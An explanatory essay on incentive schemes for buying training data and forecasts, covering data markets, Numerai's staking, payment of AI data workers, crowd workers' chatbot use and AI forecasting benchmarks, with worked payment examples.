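To bet on a change, a participant has to know how to improve the program, and a patient whose medical record would help train it usually doesn't. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015) proposes that the market work out the change for her. She hands over her record, and the market adjusts the program slightly, as a standard training algorithm would after seeing one more example. She then owns the bet on that adjustment, and her profit depends on whether it improves predictions on a test case.

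Suppose the program forecasts whether a patient will respond to a drug. Its forecast starts at 50%, the true response rate is 70%, and the sponsor uses logarithmic payments with a scale of $100. A record of a patient who responded moves the forecast to 52% and earns $1.52 on average. A record of one who didn't moves it to 48% and loses $1.68 on average. Since 70% of patients respond, a record chosen at random earns 56 cents on average. Once the forecast has reached 70%, a similar adjustment loses about 6 cents on average, because it can only move the forecast away from the truth.

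The sponsor in this example can lose at most $69, and on average it pays about $8 to move the forecast from 50% to 70%. That is cheap for the sponsor, but it leaves little money for the sellers, and most of it goes to those who arrive early. Waggoner and colleagues assume that people already have the data and leave the cost of acquiring it for later work. A market like this may therefore attract people who already have records, but it may not pay enough for anyone to collect new ones.

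Selling a record can also reveal it, since anyone who watches the program change can try to work out why. The proposed remedy is differential privacy, a guarantee that the published results would look almost the same whether or not any one person had taken part. The market provides this by adding random noise to what it publishes. Separate noise for every record would make the program too inaccurate, so the market adds noise to subtotals and reuses them. With 1,000 sellers, each record goes into at most about ten subtotals.

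Noise makes the price wrong, and traders can make money by correcting it. Waggoner and colleagues propose a small transaction fee to discourage this. Other researchers later proved that private markets of this type can still cost the sponsor an unlimited amount in the worst case. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) presents a design that keeps the records private and limits the sponsor's loss.

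### Deposits in place of a test set

Harris and Waggoner (2019) turned these ideas into working software at Microsoft, described in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*. The software runs on Ethereum, a public network of computers that can hold people's deposits and release them according to a published program. Anyone can use the model for free, and anyone can add training data.

In one version, a provider puts up a bounty and a test set, and contributors earn money as in Abernethy and Frongillo's scheme. If the bounty is 1,000 units and the error falls from 0.40 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the contributors share 250 units. The remaining 750 units stay locked permanently.

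The provider does not get the remainder back, which protects contributors if the provider is dishonest. Otherwise, the provider could save money by choosing a mislabelled test set on which honest data would not help. It could also submit matching false data under another name and win the honest contributors' deposits. The provider must also split the test set into 100 parts and publish a digital fingerprint of each before anyone contributes. The software immediately releases ten randomly chosen parts for contributors to inspect, and the fingerprints prevent the provider from changing the rest.

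Another version needs no test set. A contributor leaves a deposit with each labelled example and gets it back if, after a waiting period of perhaps a week, the model gives the same label. If the model gives a different label, people whose earlier data passed this check can claim shares of the deposit. Contributors therefore earn money only from other people's bad data. If everyone sends good data, they all get their deposits back, minus the network's fee. In May 2019 that fee was 19 to 26 cents per example, more than the 5 cents of effort the example worker spends on a careful look.

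Harris and Waggoner simulated this version with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker submitted bad data, spending about twice as much on deposits as an honest contributor for about a sixth as many examples. The model stayed accurate and the honest contributor made a profit. One simulated attacker is a weak test, because real attackers can change tactics when they see what fails.

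Harris and Waggoner list some of those tactics. People can get their deposits back without improving the model much by sending only examples it already labels correctly. In response, the software could reject examples that are too similar to earlier ones. Someone could also use a second account to reclaim a lost deposit, so the rules divide lost deposits according to how much good data each person has contributed.

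Using the model to judge contributions creates a problem that is harder to fix. An honest contributor is most likely to lose her deposit on the examples the model gets wrong, which are also the most useful ones. She gets the deposit back only if her label, together with similar data from other people, changes the model's answer before the waiting period ends.

### Numerai's staked predictions

Numerai, a company that runs a hedge fund, buys stock-market predictions from outside data scientists and combines them into its Meta Model, which guides the fund's trading. According to Numerai's *Staking*, participants can back their predictions with NMR, the company's own cryptocurrency. They gain NMR if their predictions score well and lose some or all of their stake if they score badly. Numerai destroys the lost NMR instead of keeping it.

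The stakes also determine how much influence each person has. Numerai scores unstaked predictions but gives them no weight in the Meta Model. Among thousands of submissions, some random ones will do well by luck, and Numerai reasons that people won't risk their own money on predictions they don't believe in. A prediction market gives more influence to people who bet more, for much the same reason.

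For rounds opening from 6 November 2026, Numerai planned to pay participants in its main tournament according to two scores measured over 60 days. The first measures how well a participant's predictions match what stocks later did. The second, called Meta Model Contribution, measures how well they match after Numerai removes the part that the Meta Model already contains. The return on a participant's stake would be 8 times the first score plus 32 times the second, so scores of 0.01 and 0.005 would earn 24%. No one could gain more than 200% of a stake or lose more than 100%.

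Numerai adopted this formula after trying several others that participants could exploit or didn't trust. It used to pay bonuses for high rank, and participants realised they could submit one set of predictions from one account and the exact opposite from another. The gain on one stake cancelled the loss on the other, and whichever account did well had a chance of the bonus. Numerai had dropped rank from its payouts by the time of a forum thread called *Question on Staking and Payouts*.

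Numerai's *True Contribution Details* explains that participants could also earn large payouts for a while without cheating, by betting heavily on a few characteristics that many stocks share. The fund limits such bets when it builds its portfolio, so these predictions hardly affected what it bought. Numerai therefore started paying for True Contribution, an estimate of how much each person's predictions improved the portfolio's returns.

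In principle this was exactly what the company wanted to buy, but it was hard to maintain. Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* points out that the estimate depended on the size of the funds and on the settings of the program that built the portfolio, which differed between the company's two funds and changed over time. Participants couldn't calculate the score themselves, so they couldn't tell how to improve it. From January 2024, Numerai replaced it with Meta Model Contribution, which it found more stable. This simpler score is less closely tied to what the fund earns, but participants can calculate it themselves and so work out how to improve it.

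The new rules could make it profitable again to submit opposite predictions. If one set earns 150% of its stake, its opposite loses only 100%, because losses are capped. Someone who staked the same amount on both would make a profit without knowing anything about stocks. This works only when a score is extreme, which may be rare. Numerai also planned to reduce positive payouts, but not losses, for predictions that change a lot from round to round, starting on 14 November 2026. That would make the strategy less profitable.

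Numerai shows that staked contributions can work at considerable scale. Numerai (2025) reported paying out $251,850 in NMR in a single month, and in July 2026 Numerai said that participants had staked more than 1.1 million NMR. According to crypto.news' *numerai raises 30m to build the last hedge fund*, J.P. Morgan Asset Management agreed in 2025 to put up to $500 million into Numerai's funds. These figures don't show that stakes produce better predictions than ordinary pay would, since Numerai has no comparison group. Numerai also gets the correct answers free from the stock market, an advantage few buyers of data share.

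Numerai measures everyone against the same Meta Model at the same time, so its payments don't cancel out as they do in Abernethy and Frongillo's scheme, and its costs can grow with the total amount staked. The *Staking* rules for its sister tournament, Signals, address this by shrinking all gains and losses once the total passes 36,000 NMR. If participants stake twice that amount, each return is halved.

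### Who gets the credit

Numerai participants objected to the contribution score in a forum thread called *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*. One argued that if the Meta Model became perfect, everybody's contribution would be zero, although Numerai would still need their predictions to build it each round. Someone defending the score replied that a person whose predictions are accurate but add nothing has only a model that Numerai and others already know about. The disagreement arises because what a contribution adds depends on what the requester already has.

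Suppose two hospitals offer records to a requester, and the records together improve its model by $100.

| How the requester pays | Both hospitals have the same records | The records help only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | $100 to the earlier hospital, $0 to the later | $0 to the earlier hospital, $100 to the later |
| By what the model would lose without each hospital | $0 each | $100 each |
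| By the average over both orders | $50 each | $50 each |

Paying hospitals for the improvement their records add, in order of arrival, always costs the requester $100, but it encourages them to submit early when their records overlap and to wait when their records complement each other. Traders in prediction markets have the same incentives. Paying each hospital by how much worse the model would be without its records, which is close to Numerai's approach, can cost the requester nothing or twice what the records are worth.

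Averaging each contributor's payment over all possible orders of arrival seems the fairest, and economists call the result the Shapley value. But ten contributors can arrive in about 3.6 million orders, so a requester usually has to estimate it. The Shapley value also rewards duplicates. If one of two hospitals with the same records submitted them under two names, it would collect about $67 of the $100 instead of $50.

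### When the improvement is too small to measure

To pay for improvement, a requester needs a test set with correct answers that participants haven't seen. The test cases also need to resemble the ones the requester will use the model on, since participants will improve whatever the test measures. When correct answers aren't available, as with many comparisons of chatbot replies, the requester could test the model on new human judgments instead, but these are noisy.

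Measurement noise makes it impractical to pay for individual labels by how much they improve a large language model. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 100,000 comparisons, and people then prefer its replies to the old version's 60% of the time. If all the labels helped equally, each one raised that figure by 0.0001 percentage points. A test with n judgments has a typical error of about 50/√n points, so it would take 250 billion judgments to reduce the error to the size of one label's effect. The developer would also have to retrain the model without each label to measure its effect. The results would come long after the worker had finished, too late for her to connect her pay with the care she had taken.

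The developer could more realistically measure the effect of a large batch. If one labelling company supplied 10,000 of the labels, they would account for about 1 percentage point of the improvement. A test with 10,000 judgments has a typical error of half a point, which is just small enough to tell the batch's effect from zero, so evaluating the batch would take as many judgments as the batch contains. Even if the developer paid the company this way, the company would still need gold questions, or comparisons between workers, to give each worker a reason to be careful.

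## Human data and forecasting when participants can use AI

AI developers buy much of their human data from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit people and usually pay them by the hour. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time contract specialists. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge in 2026, explains that a computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, detailed checklists of what a good answer contains. Other workers grade the rubrics, write ideal answers, or score a chatbot's replies against a rubric.

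Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers graduates $50 to $60 an hour to write research questions and answers. On 4 December 2026, companies' median rates for law, medicine and finance work open to Americans ranged from $24 at one company to $300 at Surge AI, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs. This broad category mixes junior and senior jobs, so the gap for identical work is probably smaller.

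An advertised pay rate may not last. Dzieza describes about 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the project would run to the end of the year, but in November it cancelled the project and invited them to do the same job in a new one at $16. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, also describes Mercor scrapping thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates.

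Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) summarised. At that average rate, a developer pays about $24 for an hour of work that earns the contractor $16.

### Monitored hours and cancelled projects

Workers paid by the hour don't earn more by rushing, as they can when paid per task, but the company has to check that they worked the hours they claim. Mercor requires workers to install monitoring software called Insightful, which tracks their time to the second and can lead to deductions for time it classes as unproductive. Workers told Dzieza that target times kept shrinking and that managers threatened to remove people who were too slow. Some switched off the software and worked unpaid to look faster.

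One retail expert's time target was cut from eight hours per task to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, the time-tracking software, asked chatbots for help, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The data companies all forbid this. The shorter deadline gave her a reason to cheat, and Insightful couldn't catch her because it recorded her work only while she left it on.

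Quality depends mostly on reviewers and the threat of removal. That threat is stronger when the job is good and likely to continue. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour for 15 hours a week and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, so losing the job would cost her $450 a week. Working carelessly saves effort that she values at $90 a week. If she expects the project to last ten more weeks, carelessness stops being worthwhile once it raises her weekly risk of removal by 2 percentage points. If she expects it to last two more weeks, the threshold is 10 points. Mercor's listing says that projects may be "concluded early", and each sudden cancellation gives workers less reason to protect their place on the next project.

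### A dataset that paid for good questions

Rein and colleagues paid writers for quality when they built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in November 2023. They wanted questions that specialists could answer and other clever people could not, even with a search engine. Writers received a base payment, plus a bonus for each of two experts in the field who answered their question correctly and for each of three non-experts who got it wrong. The non-experts were specialists in other fields, and they earned bonuses for right answers, so they had a reason to try. Pay across the project averaged roughly $95 an hour.

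The two kinds of bonus work against each other's loopholes. Suppose they were $20 for each expert and $15 for each non-expert, and a writer could produce any of these questions:

| Question | Bonus from experts | Bonus from non-experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy, so everyone gets it right | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Wrong answer key, so nobody matches it | $0 | $45 | $45 |
| Hard but fair, so experts know it and the others guess among four options | $40 | $33.75 | $73.75 |

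Question writers would earn as much for an easy question as for a good one if they received only the experts' bonus, and they would earn the most for a wrong question if they received only the non-experts' bonus.

Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would have given 25%. These results show that the questions were much harder for non-experts than for experts, as intended. They don't show how much the bonuses contributed, because no group of writers worked for flat pay and the researchers also filtered the questions.

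The rule also depended on non-experts failing to answer the questions. They could use anything on the internet except AI chatbots, and GPT-4, the best model Rein and colleagues tested, scored only 39%. Models have since overtaken the experts, so a non-expert who secretly used one now would cost the writer her bonus. Data companies have partly replaced non-experts with a model. Dzieza describes projects that ask workers for "stumpers", requests that make the client's AI fail. Paying whenever the model fails would reward wrong answer keys, as in the table, so someone still has to check that an expert can answer.

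### What a free answer does to each payment rule

All the payments for the example worker were based on her being right half the time without a careful look. With a chatbot, she can paste in the question and get a good answer with almost no effort. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time and she is right 80% of the time after a careful look, the careful look adds only 5 percentage points, and the bonus for a correct answer has to rise from 16⅔ cents to a dollar to make it worthwhile. Once the chatbot is as accurate as she is, no bonus for correct answers gives her a reason to look carefully.

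Her own careful look may still be useful to the requester, since she and the chatbot make different mistakes. Suppose their errors are independent given the truth. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and she agrees with it, the answer is 97% likely to be right. If she disagrees, the chatbot's answer is only 69% likely to be right. Rules that pay her based on the probabilities she reports can reward her for looking, but a bonus for correct answers can't, because she would give the chatbot's answer either way. The table gives the average payment that makes her careful look worthwhile.

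| Chatbot's accuracy | Bonus for a correct answer | Quadratic rule, no charges | Market maker that opens at the chatbot's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no help) | 13.3 cents | 46.7 cents | 5 cents |
| 75% | 80 cents | 78 cents | 5 cents |
| 90% | No bonus is enough | $3.05 | 5 cents |

The market maker stays cheap because it pays only for changes to a forecast the requester already has, and someone who copies the chatbot changes nothing. However, the stakes grow, and in the last row a participant has to risk 90 cents to earn an average of 5 cents.

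Gold questions fail when a chatbot can answer them. Liu, Cai and colleagues had a program pick the pairs of replies where it could most confidently predict which was better, so an annotator who pastes everything into a chatbot should pass easily. Asking her the same question twice doesn't help much either, since a chatbot usually gives the same answer. Requesters could choose gold questions that current models get wrong, but those are expensive to find and a new model may solve them.

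Copying from AI most undermines schemes that pay workers for agreeing with each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays the example worker 27.8 cents when her answer matches a colleague's on the same picture and deducts the same amount when their answers match on unrelated pictures. If both copy the same chatbot, they match every time on the same picture and half the time on unrelated ones. Each then earns 13.9 cents on average without doing the work, even if the chatbot is wrong half the time. Two careful workers average 5 cents each, which only covers their effort.

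### How many workers use AI

Estimates of the share of crowd workers who use AI range from almost none to most. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for either admitting to using AI or pasting text in a way that suggested it, although both groups had approval rates above 98%. The Mechanical Turk figure may include people who weren't reading the questions, and about 41% of respondents there had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that some were working together.

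The suspected AI answers were longer and covered more themes than the human answers, but they were more similar to one another. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users across the study named a scientist, while only one other person did.

The newest and largest study found a much lower rate. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 pieces of work done between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the pieces, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period. Two-thirds of the workers had used it for this work at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

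Sehgal and colleagues observed what people did, whereas most earlier estimates relied on workers admitting to AI use or on detection software. Their figure could still be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users. Most importantly, it covers a wide mix of studies on one carefully run site, so it may not apply to a particular task or to other sites. Earlier researchers estimated that a third or more of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise texts, a tedious job that chatbots do well. A short survey may be quicker to click through without a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took longer than the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

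Workers who used AI were almost never penalised. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted work that Sehgal and colleagues found and 99.7% of the rest. On a survey that pays $1.25, the extra risk of rejection would cost a worker about an eighth of a cent. Even when the instructions explicitly banned AI, researchers paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions on which they had made a decision. Researchers who suspect AI use often aren't sure enough to act. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 39% rejected the work and 30% took no action.

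### Making AI use harder or less profitable

Requesters can ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they detected no AI use among 50 people, down from 8%, a difference of only four people. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell but remained above 27.5%, and 29% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Disabling copying and pasting didn't give people a reason to think, and some seem to have replaced AI answers with careless ones.

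Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across many studies instead of judging each answer. Without the heaviest 5% of AI users, the rate of AI use in their data would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. A platform would have to identify those people in advance, which is harder than finding them afterwards in donated chat histories.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, modify Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule. The requester also asks a chatbot each question, then picks the unrelated item from those on which the chatbot gave the same answer as on the item being scored.

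Suppose the chatbot called both pictures dogs. Two workers who copied it will say "dog" about both, so the reward and the charge cancel and they earn nothing. Careful workers tend to disagree with the chatbot on the same pictures, because it got those wrong, so they agree with each other more often on the same picture than on different pictures.

For the example worker, the difference is 13.5 points if the chatbot is right 75% of the time, so the reward has to be 37 cents instead of 27.8 cents. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the reward has to be 77 cents. A more accurate chatbot makes fewer mistakes, which leaves careful people less to agree about beyond what it already said.

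The method also needs the requester's chatbot to resemble the ones workers use. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of subjective labels and five AI models. When workers and the requester used the same model, people's answers were more strongly related to each other than the chatbot's were, after controlling for the answers the requester got from the model. But some agreement between chatbot answers usually remained, so copying could still earn a little. The method can catch someone who copies or guesses on part of the job, but it gives no firm guarantee against someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. The cheating in their tests was simulated, and nobody has yet paid real workers this way.

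For written answers, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses an AI as the forecaster in a peer prediction rule. The AI reads one reviewer's review and predicts what another reviewer will write, and the first reviewer earns more if their review improves the prediction. In a second version, the AI also sees a synopsis of the item being reviewed, so a reviewer gains little by repeating what anyone could get from the synopsis. The proofs assume that the AI predicts human reviews accurately.

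### Whether higher pay can restore quality

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that none of this addresses the cause. In their account, money gradually replaces people's own interest in the work. Platforms respond with more pay and tighter control, and workers look for the fastest way to finish, which is now to use a chatbot. Splitting work into tiny repetitive tasks makes the problem worse. They point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce some of the most valuable text used to train AI, and propose collecting data through games that people would play anyway.

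The bonus experiments support only part of this, since extra money often improved the work and there was little sign that pay destroyed interest in paid online tasks. Santy and colleagues rely on a 1973 experiment in which children who had expected a reward for drawing later drew less when no reward was offered, whereas labellers are still being paid. Wikipedia's editors also choose their subjects, and it's hard to imagine volunteers comparing 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies.

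The Prolific data don't fit a downward spiral either. Paid participants who had almost no risk of being caught did 99% of their work without ChatGPT, and that rate stayed flat for three years. Better-paid work was more likely to involve AI, even after the researchers allowed for its length, which gives the argument some support. But this is a correlation, and the reason may be that better-paid tasks are harder.

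Santy and colleagues are nevertheless right that higher pay alone won't restore quality, for a simpler reason. A bonus rewards an answer that passes a check. In 2015, workers had to read the article to earn the proofreading bonus, but today they could paste it into a chatbot that would find the typos. Raising the bonus would make both methods more attractive, and the chatbot takes less effort. A requester who only wants the typos found loses nothing, but one who wants a person's own opinion has no use for a chatbot's answer, however good it is.

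Working conditions may matter more than the pay rate. One of Dzieza's interviewees enjoyed her first Mercor project, which paid well and gave her several hours per task. A later, nearly identical project paid $8 an hour less and required more work in the same time. Better pay and longer deadlines would remove a reason to cheat but would not detect cheating.

### AI forecasters against crowds

AI also competes with people in forecasting, where the requester usually has no reason to prefer a human answer. ForecastBench is a benchmark that scores AI systems and people on questions about future events. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises its early results, in which superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best models 0.122. The models were shown the crowd's forecasts on some questions, and without them their error was 0.136.

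By 20 April 2026, the best AI systems were clearly forecasting better than the public, but not as well as superforecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces that day's leaderboard, on which the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9 and the best AI systems about 68 (higher is better). The gap was wider on questions taken from prediction markets, where the superforecasters scored 80.3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 75.6, than on questions generated from data series, where the superforecasters scored 63.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 61.5. Several of the top systems again used the crowd's forecast, so part of their accuracy came from people. This leaderboard is more than seven months old, and newer models have come out since.

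*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a large forecasting system, rates AI as about equal to active human forecasters but still behind teams of top professionals, and expects it to catch up with those teams within one or two years. It estimates that one high-quality AI forecast costs about a dollar, so forecasting a question every day for three months would cost about $90. The Good Judgment Project's 139 superforecasters cost about $360 a question.

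Buying more AI forecasts doesn't help as much as buying more human ones. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined different models' forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus and found that many leading models make similar predictions. The best combinations included accurate models that disagreed with the rest. xAI's Grok 4 improved the combined forecasts more than its own accuracy would suggest because its errors differed from those of other models.

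Forecasts from a human crowd that consults AI may not be independent. The Good Judgment Project's adjustment can turn an average of 80% into 94%, which makes sense only if people have separate evidence. If everyone got the 80% from the same model, the combined forecast should stay at 80%. A requester who applies the adjustment without knowing that the forecasts share a source will publish forecasts that are far too confident.

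A proper scoring rule pays based only on the stated probability and the outcome, so the same forecast earns the same reward whether it came from a person or an AI. People who use AI therefore have an incentive to check its answer and correct it when they know better. That advantage disappears when the outcome is too far away and organisers score forecasters against each other's forecasts instead. Under reciprocal scoring, for example, the easiest way to predict another group's forecasts may be to ask the model that group is using.

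A requester can still waste money by paying per person. Under the quadratic rule without charges, at a scale of $1, someone who relays a good AI forecast collects about 90 cents, so a hundred people relaying it collect about $90 for something the requester could have bought for a dollar. Extra accounts are also a danger, because a chatbot can fill them with plausible forecasts. In the ELF lottery, ten equally accurate forecasters each have a 10% chance of winning a question. If one of them adds ten equally accurate accounts, her chance rises to 55%. Extra accounts would not help her with Hanson's market maker, because moving the price from 50% to 80% pays the same in one trade as in ten.
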